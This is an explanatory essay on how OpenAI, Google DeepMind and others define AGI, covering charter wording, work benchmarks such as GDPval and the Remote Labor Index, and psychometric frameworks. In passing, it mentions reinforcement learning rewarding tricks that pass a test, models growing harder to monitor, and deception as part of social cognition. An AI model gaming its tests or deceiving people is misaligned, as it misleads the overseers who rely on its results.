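# How frontier AI laboratories define AGI, and what readiness for it could mean in practice

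## What the terms mean and what an operational definition needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models name it as their goal, but they disagree about what would count. The disagreement matters because some promises take effect only when AGI arrives or comes near. The clearest example is in the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It cited this clause again in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

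For OpenAI to keep its promise, somebody has to decide that a rival is close to building AGI. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and doesn't say who would judge the odds. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board, a rival laboratory and a court could apply that definition to the same model and disagree about whether the condition had been met.

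### Where the term comes from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that this technology and molecular manufacturing would upset the stalemate that nuclear weapons had produced. If advanced AI could run military production without people, a country could rearm very quickly, and rivals of roughly equal strength would each feel pressure to begin first. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

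The AI researcher Ben Goertzel did not know of Gubrud's paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book they were editing on powerful AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001.

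Goertzel and Pennachin rejected "strong AI", a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using, partly because it made every existing system "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess machine like Deep Blue. The phrase also had a separate meaning in philosophy, where John Searle used it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind does have one. Goertzel acknowledged that "AGI" had faults too. No real system will ever be totally general, he wrote, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. If generality comes in degrees, the term alone doesn't specify how much of it is enough.

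The early definitions already pulled apart. Gubrud's yardstick was the human brain, and his test was practical use. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones their makers had not prepared them for. That description contains no comparison with people at all. By 2026 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, could list eight definitions in circulation. The list runs from AI that does most economically valuable work to AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (The authors work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of their prose, which the authors then checked and revised.)

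The definitions that matter most come from the frontier laboratories, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability available. Sarma and colleagues apply the label to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which released major new models within 25 days of one another in late 2025. Others have joined the pursuit. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* (2025), Meta had by then renamed its AI research arm to stress "superintelligence", AI well beyond human ability, and Microsoft had set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. The group has no fixed membership because the frontier moves with each release.

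### How a laboratory makes a model and turns it into an agent

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models: neural networks with billions or more of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the laboratory feeds the network an enormous body of text and code, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher one. Engineers follow progress by the average error on text that the network has not seen. For N tokens, the error is

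L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it).

This measure is called log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss (L), and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, when L is calculated with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is related to how well it does a job but is not the same thing.

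A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so laboratories train it further in a stage called post-training. They typically start with examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. One risk is that a reward for passing a test also rewards any trick that passes it. Laboratories use post-training to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers (its chain of thought), to work with tools and to refuse certain requests. Two versions of one pretrained model can therefore behave quite differently, though they share nearly all their knowledge.

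On its own, the finished model takes in text or images, produces an output and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by building a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes as a response that triggers a tool to run. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to what the model can see and calls the model again. The model proposes an edit, the harness runs the tests and returns the failures, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. *Defining AI Agents* also notes that developers define "agent" differently. OpenAI's wording stresses completing tasks independently on the user's behalf,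 while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use.

The harness a model runs in changes its test results, which complicates any definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the bare model would not represent what people actually use. However, some tests then no longer measure what they were designed to measure. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, for example, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. At a minimum, they recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools. The question "is this model AGI?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

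### Five questions for an operational definition

A definition is operational if people other than its writer can apply it and reach the same answer. It has to specify what to measure, which people to compare the AI against, what level counts as a pass, who judges, and what follows from a pass.

A driving test specifies what is measured, the standard of comparison, the pass mark, who judges and what a pass allows. In Britain the examiner assesses control of the car, observation and judgement on public roads, and compares the candidate with a competent ordinary driver. A candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The examiner works for a government agency and has no stake in the driving school. A pass brings a full licence and the right to drive alone. People argue that the test is too easy or should include motorways, but they very rarely argue about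 whether a particular candidate has passed.

The first difficulty in testing for AGI is choosing what to measure. A tester could measure paid work, mental abilities or effects on the economy, and a system may do well on one of these and badly on another. The tester then needs tasks that isolate the chosen ability, and needs to keep them private, because correct answers show little if they were in the model's training data. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results on repeated attempts at one task, especially a task with many steps. A single impressive run is therefore weak evidence.

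The choice of people to compare a system with matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other definitions in the list by Sarma and colleagues use a typical member of a profession, or the best human professionals in almost every cognitive field. A system could beat the median adult at legal reasoning but lose to any practising lawyer, so whether it passed would depend on the comparison group chosen before the test.

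The required level of performance is a separate choice. A system that scores above the human median on every ability matches at least half the sample, while one that scores at the 99th percentile on every ability matches almost everyone in it. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even at the 99th percentile, because no practical sample captures the full range of what people can do. Averaging scores also affects the result, because it lets strength in mathematics make up for poor memory. An uneven system can then pass, though it would fail if every ability had to meet the threshold.

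Small changes in wording can have large effects. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The two targets sound nearly alike, but their median dates are 69 years apart, so part of the gap must come from how people read the questions. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they had in mind and how much time they thought they had.

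Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. A laboratory that grades its own model has an obvious interest in the grade. Outside judges need definite criteria, but precision has a drawback. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people predict when AGI will come, have to write criteria that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target to something easier than most people mean by AGI. It probably also makes the predicted dates earlier.

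Most writers don't say what happens after a system passes a test for AGI. The protocol of Burnell and colleagues covers tasks, people, a range of levels and outside auditors, but attaches no consequence to any score. OpenAI's Charter sets a serious consequence but specifies no test and nobody to judge whether AGI has been reached. Combining the two would not be simple, because a company that must stop competing once somebody reaches AGI has a reason to read the definition strictly, while a company that wants investors or headlines has a reason to read it loosely.

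### Capability, danger and readiness

"This system is AGI", "this system is dangerous" and "this company is ready for it" are separate claims, though people often treat them as one claim, or as claims that must all be true or all be false. Calling a system AGI describes what it can do. Whether it is dangerous depends on particular abilities, how it tends to behave and who can access it. Readiness is a property of companies and governments. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, defines it as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially.

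Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI "under any definition", and name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as likely areas. This seems right, because a model that can break into hospital networks is a serious problem even if it cannot plan a journey or learn a new board game. Conversely, a system might do most paid work, and so count as AGI under an economic definition, without the independent pursuit of goals that worries many safety researchers. Criminals could still misuse such a system. Capability scores also don't measure how a system will act. Burnell and colleagues exclude what they call propensities, such as willingness to take risks or alignment with human values, and say that testers must evaluate them separately.

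The claims also differ in timing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it enters widely used products and when it later has a measurable effect on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing took two to four decades to appear after factories adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Labour policy can perhaps wait for visible effects, but security measures can't, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or lose control of it, before the public knows it exists.

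Readiness can therefore be missing well before AGI, because it lapses whenever a model improves faster than the safeguards around it. In the principles it published in April 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety or societal problems with governments and others "before proceeding further". One such period came in September, when OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, according to a company statement reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also said that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen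 security and alignment. These are the companies' own accounts, and they do not show how far the safeguards had fallen behind. But both companies cited unfinished safety work on the models at hand, and neither needed to settle whether those models were AGI before it stopped.

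## AGI as economic performance: OpenAI's charter definition

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Every phrase in this definition has more than one reasonable reading, although it sounds precise.

### What each phrase leaves open

"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that takes a complete brief from a person and works alone until the task is done. It could also require the system to find out what the client wants, notice when the brief is wrong and correct its own mistakes. A stricter reading might require it to decide which work to take on, as a business owner does. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. A collection of narrow programs might qualify, with one for tax returns and another for radiology, even if no single program could do both.

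"Humans" presumably means people who do the job in question, because the median adult can't do a surgeon's or an electrician's work. It could still mean average workers or experts, whose abilities differ widely. It is also unclear whether "outperform" includes matching human performance, or whether it takes cost into account. A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer, but at ten times the lawyer's fee, would qualify only if cost is ignored. The human standard also rises as workers adopt AI tools, because a new system then has to beat a lawyer equipped with the previous one.

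"Most" probably means more than half, but that could be measured in tasks, jobs or wages. If AI could do 60% of the tasks in every occupation, it would do most tasks without being able to do any job in full.

"Economically valuable work" ordinarily includes nursing, roofing and cooking, but researchers who test AI on paid work tend to leave out physical work, which makes the target much easier for a system without a body. The phrase also has no date attached, so it could cover the jobs of 2018, today's jobs, or the jobs that remain after AI has taken over some of them. If it covers only the remaining jobs, AI could hardly ever pass, because people would keep moving to work they do better than AI.

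A hypothetical economy shows how much these choices matter. It has 60 desk tasks, which account for 70% of all wages, and 40 physical tasks, which account for the other 30%. An AI system outperforms the people who do the work at 45 of the desk tasks and none of the physical ones. Those 45 tasks account for 48% of all wages.

The system fails when measured against all work, whether the tester counts tasks (45%) or wages (48%). It passes both ways when measured against desk work alone, with 45 of 60 tasks (75%) and 48 of 70 points of wages (69%). If employers then adopt the system and pay for those 45 tasks falls by half, while all other pay stays the same, the tasks account for 24 of 76 points instead of 48 of 100. The system's share of all wages drops to about 32%, although it works as well as before.

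| Invented economy | Share of tasks | Share of wages | Share of wages after pay for the 45 tasks halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 45% | 48% | 32% |
| Desk work only | 75% | 69% | 52% |

A tester could prevent the drop by fixing wages at base-year levels, as statisticians do for some price indexes, but the results would then reflect an economy that partly no longer existed.

### Why tasks are not jobs

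Counting tasks can also overstate a system's ability, because many tasks are steps in a longer piece of work. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the system succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the whole job only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). To complete the job half the time, it would need a success rate of about 93% on each step, and to complete it 90% of the time, it would need about 99%.

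Signal65, an analyst firm, reports a milder case. The best model it had measured completes 98.6% of single tasks but only about 90% of five-step workflows for IT professionals. Compounding the single-task failure rate over five steps would lower completion only to 93%. The rest of the drop comes from steps in which the model has to retrieve information.

Real steps are rarely independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Failures tend to cluster in the same difficult jobs, which leaves more of the other jobs free of errors than the formula implies. An agent may also catch and repair an early mistake. But a success rate measured on clean inputs may fall when the system has to build on its own slightly flawed work. People make mistakes too, so a fair test would compare people and AI systems on the finished job.

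A single step that the system can't do at all is a bigger obstacle. An AI that beats surveyors at nine parts of their job but can't visit the site can't complete a survey by itself, so the employer keeps the surveyor and changes what the surveyor does. Brand and Burnham (2026) expect a similar change across desk jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, they argue that even if AI came close to perfect scores on today's tests of paid work, workers would shift towards planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers have since coding agents arrived.

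### The case for defining AGI by work

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to define AGI by work. Much of the public interest in AGI concerns its effects on jobs, incomes and the distribution of power, which depend heavily on what AI can do better than the people now paid to do it. The definition also requires no theory of intelligence. A client can judge a contract by whether it holds up in court, regardless of whether the system that drafted it "understands" law. The same test would still apply if engineers replaced language models with a quite different design. Paid work also has outside judges, because customers have a reason to check what they pay for, such as by comparing a floor plan with the building.

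Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that an AI that automated all current remote work, and was not merely fitted to those particular jobs, would probably have many of the general abilities that let people learn new ones. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced human calculators, but those workers could retrain for tasks that no calculator could do. If the argument is right, an economic test can identify a general system without making generality a criterion. This seems plausible for *all* remote work, but the argument is much weaker for *most* work, because the remaining work could require an ability the AI lacks.

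If AI did a job better than people, the effect would appear in the economy only after a long delay. In some jobs it would not appear at all, because an employer may keep a person in the role if the law requires a human signature. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, therefore tested models directly on samples of professional work.

### GDPval: professional tasks

GDPval is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they considered only occupations in which at least 60% of tasks were digital, and chose those with the highest total pay. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

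Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and an expert's finished product. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. In one task that Brand and Burnham summarise, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list, using World Health Organization standards that the model must find online. To score a model on a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the expert's, without labels, and choose the better one or call a tie.

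The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). If "outperform" is taken literally, only the wins count. Both figures are above half, and the comparison is with experienced professionals, which is stricter than the charter's "humans" requires. But human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

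Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GDPval tasks on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026. Its version ranks models against one another and, as Brand and Burnham point out, does not compare them with human work. The rankings therefore don't show how often a model beats a professional.

The GDPval paper also contains a cost calculation that shows why autonomy matters. An expert needs 404 minutes on average for a task in the public subset, while GPT-5 needs about four and a half, so on raw speed the model is 90 times as fast. But somebody has to check its work, which takes about 109 minutes. Suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the model's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

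T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the expert's own time. GPT-5 won outright 39% of the time, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The ninetyfold advantage shrinks to a saving of 11%. By the same formula, a model with a win rate below roughly 28% wastes the expert's time, and the older GPT-4o, at 12.5%, did. A system whose work nobody needed to check would keep nearly all of the ninetyfold gain.

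The calculation is biased against AI because it counts the time spent reviewing a model's work but not a colleague's. It also favors AI by leaving out the cost of disasters. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the attempts that GPT-5 had lost, and the experts put about 3% in the worst class, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

GDPval is weaker evidence of whether a system can work out for itself what a job requires. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt and can't ask questions. GPT-5 did worse on shortened requests, which averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GDPval also excludes manual work, conversation between people, proprietary software and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, which together may take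 up much of a professional's week.

### The Remote Labor Index: freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 240 finished projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few very long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

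An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which a majority of evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

Manus, the best agent at launch in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, with agents submitting corrupt files, drawing a house that changed shape from one view to the next, or delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Measured by pay, Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its score is therefore about twice as high if "most" in OpenAI's definition refers to the number of projects rather than their pay.

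Scores have since risen quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also ranks first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, which does not include GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this improvement comes from a better harness. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For the new results, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. But Opus 4.5, an earlier model, scored only about 4% even with more time and software than in the first round, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from the newer models themselves. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150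 per project, which is less than the median freelancer's price but still a significant fraction of it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human evaluators' acceptance rate on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and current agents are poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but it is a bad way to decide whether a system meets a fixed threshold, which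 the charter definition requires.

### Why the two scores can disagree

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on RLI, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of real-world, economically valuable work. Much of the gap comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, with results in text or office files. RLI projects had to produce something evaluators could view or hear in a web browser, which tilts the collection towards video, design and 3D models, where AI is weaker. Brand and Burnham add that some standard tools, such as Photoshop, did not run on the Linux desktop that agents used, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes.

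They also mention length, since RLI projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. The evidence that length matters is mixed. GPT-5 and its rivals won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety later found that success on RLI does not fall as human completion time rises. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, yet they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in Brand and Burnham's comparison, also has short tasks that models find hard. Its banking, consulting and law tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the best model scored 30%, though its makers deliberately chose tasks that models find hard and hid the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The type of work and the state of the files probably matter more than how long the task takes.

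The two tests also apply different standards. A GDPval grader judges which of two products is better, while an RLI evaluator decides whether a client would accept the work. Work can be mostly right and still be unacceptable. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, another leaderboard of professional tasks, lists both a score and a pass rate for each model. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% but has a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 73.1% with a pass rate of 42.6%. The scores are probably higher than the pass rates because partly correct work earns some credit but does not pass.

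Neither GDPval nor RLI estimates the share of the whole economy's work that AI can do better than people. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score on RLI might still do worse than people at work it leaves out, such as tutoring or managing a team. RLI's projects will also become outdated. Most of those with known dates came from the preceding five years, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance work is already shifting and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills.

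There may not be a clear moment at which AI passes the halfway mark. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. AI mostly improved continuously across a broad range of tasks. If that continues, different readings of the charter definition will give different dates for AGI, possibly years apart.

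### How OpenAI's own usage has shifted

OpenAI has not kept to the economic wording. In 2023 it restated its mission, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system that answered every question better than any expert but could not carry out a project might meet this description, though it would fail the charter's test. A fleet of narrow programs that did most paid work could meet only the charter's definition.

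In July 2024 the company showed its staff a scale of five levels, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can aid in invention.
5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

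Executives reportedly placed OpenAI at Level 1 and close to Level 2. None of the levels is called AGI, and Goldman asked whether AGI was supposed to arrive at Level 4, Level 5 or beyond. The charter's wording doesn't help much. Level 3 is close to the charter's phrase "highly autonomous", but an agent can act alone and still do most jobs badly. Level 5 may be too demanding, since a system could outperform most individual workers without being able to coordinate a company. The answer also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's terms with Microsoft at the time excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI.

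The term "AGI" appears twelve times in the Charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a longer document that OpenAI published in April 2026, uses it only twice, once in the mission statement and once in a passing reference to "other AGI efforts". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't define the term there. He writes instead about "superintelligence", putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, and the price of infrastructure.

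Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, takes this as a sign that OpenAI now cares less about AGI and more about a broad rollout of its technology. She connects it with a blog post Altman wrote the same month, which said that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also finds that the emphasis has moved from a future AGI to AI's current effects on work, education and administration.

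A word count is weak evidence of what a company intends, though. OpenAI might use the term less because it has lost interest in the milestone, thinks the milestone is close, or now sees the word as a liability. Its mission still depends on AGI. In the first sentence of the public policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI (2026) again promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, but without the charter's explanation of what AGI is.

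## AGI as human cognitive range: Google DeepMind, psychometric scoring and ARC

Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere define AGI by mental ability instead of paid work. They would test an AI system on tasks that use abilities such as reasoning, memory and learning, and compare its results with people's.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object to defining AGI by economic value because that value depends on deployment, which legal, ethical or social obstacles can prevent. Deployment also depends on cost, since a system that costs more to run than a person earns will replace nobody, however able it is. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the converse point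 that a narrow technology like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. They were responding to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

These arguments count against defining AGI by its economic effects. They count less against GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which test systems on paid work before anyone employs them. But a laboratory might do well on these tests by training its model on each kind of job separately, and the results would then show little about how the model would handle a kind of job it wasn't trained on.

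### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so it need not be conscious or think as people do. It also doesn't need a body, but it does need metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage its own thinking, which includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also wanted to define AGI in levels, as engineers do for self-driving cars, instead of setting a single threshold.

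The result is a grid. The rows show how well a system performs, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Bard |
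| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. That placement is debatable, because a system that beats half of all skilled workers at most jobs arguably outperforms humans already.

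The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. English composition, for example, counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. The same percentile can therefore correspond to very different shares of all adults. If one adult in ten can read music, a system at the 50th percentile of music readers beats about 95% of all adults, compared with half for a skill that everyone has. The Emerging level is very wide, since it runs from a beginner to just below the median practitioner.

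The scheme has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. The boundary between those two is its weakest part. Morris and colleagues say a system must reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks, which suggests anything over half. For a future benchmark, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They don't choose a number, and they leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some should be compulsory. A system that was Expert at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest could be Expert AGI if the threshold is over half, but narrow if it is a very high percentage.

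Morris and colleagues also write that showing a system is *not* AGI at some level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. If one such task is enough, a critic can disqualify almost any uneven system; otherwise, someone has to decide how many failures to allow. A finer scale for generality, such as the share of a fixed task list on which a system reaches each level, would avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but they did not supply a list. They thought it should keep growing, with people from many disciplines and organisations helping to write it.

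Choosing the tasks also involves value judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how researchers talk about AGI, places Levels of AGI among accounts that start from "seemingly neutral" goals such as a common language. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value, including social and artistic ones. People value different things, so the same systems would rank differently on a list weighted towards mathematics than on one weighted towards caring for children.

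### Autonomy as a separate choice

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI. Morris and colleagues put it on a scale of its own:

- Level 0: a person does everything.
- Level 1: AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, such as checking grammar.
- Level 2: AI is a consultant, with a substantial role only when someone calls on it.
- Level 3: AI is a collaborator that shares the work and the setting of goals.
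- Level 4: AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the sub-tasks.
- Level 5: AI is a fully autonomous agent.

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, someone learning to drive might want one that couldn't. Similarly, a company could build AGI and use it only as a consultant. That system would plainly count as AGI in the grid, but it is unclear whether it would under the charter's wording.

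The dangers also differ by level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues associate over-trust with AI used as a consultant, and misalignment and concentration of power with fully autonomous agents. They expected full autonomy to suit systems at the Exceptional or Superhuman level, assuming that such systems would follow people's intentions without constant oversight and consult them when needed. Developers have not waited for systems to reach those levels. The agents in the Remote Labor Index already worked on whole projects alone, and even the best of them failed at most of those projects.

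### Ten faculties

In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a larger Google DeepMind team that included Morris and two of her co-authors, set out what a test of general ability should cover. They drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide cognition into ten faculties. Two of these, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
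|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or computer actions |
| Attention | Staying on task, ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from consequences or by watching others |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and skills, and discarding outdated information |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy |
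| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, noticing and correcting errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving | Finding patterns in new problems, forming scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | Inferring what others believe, cooperating, negotiating |

Social cognition also includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge could be harmful. Training a model never to deceive anyone might therefore lower its score, unless the tester could distinguish the model's ability to deceive from its willingness to do so.

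The test has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, including some that are easy for people but hard for machines. They vary the format because a particular format, such as multiple choice, can inflate or depress a score. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The testers then work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. They report a separate result for each of the ten faculties, with its uncertainty, rather than one total.

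The paper does not include finished tests, but its descriptions show what some of them would involve. To test whether a system knows how reliable it is, a tester could collect its answers and its stated confidence in each. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A test of learning has to distinguish a system that never updates its knowledge after being corrected from one that updates but later forgets the correction. These failures look alike, but the second is a failure of memory. Most current systems learn during training or within a single session, and Burnell and colleagues think robust behaviour requires learning that lasts.

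Much of this remains untested, and the paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of the ten faculties (attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition). Many good benchmarks for the other six are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Nobody has yet shown how far weakness in a given faculty predicts failure at real work, though Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a link. They also want companies to test a system on the actual job before deploying it.

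Reporting a profile prevents strength in one faculty from hiding weakness in another, but this can still happen within a faculty. If perception is scored by combining all the perception tasks, which is the simplest method, excellent reading could make up for an inability to tell where a sound comes from. Burnell and colleagues suggest a statistical model of ability as an alternative, but that also requires someone to decide which tasks belong together.

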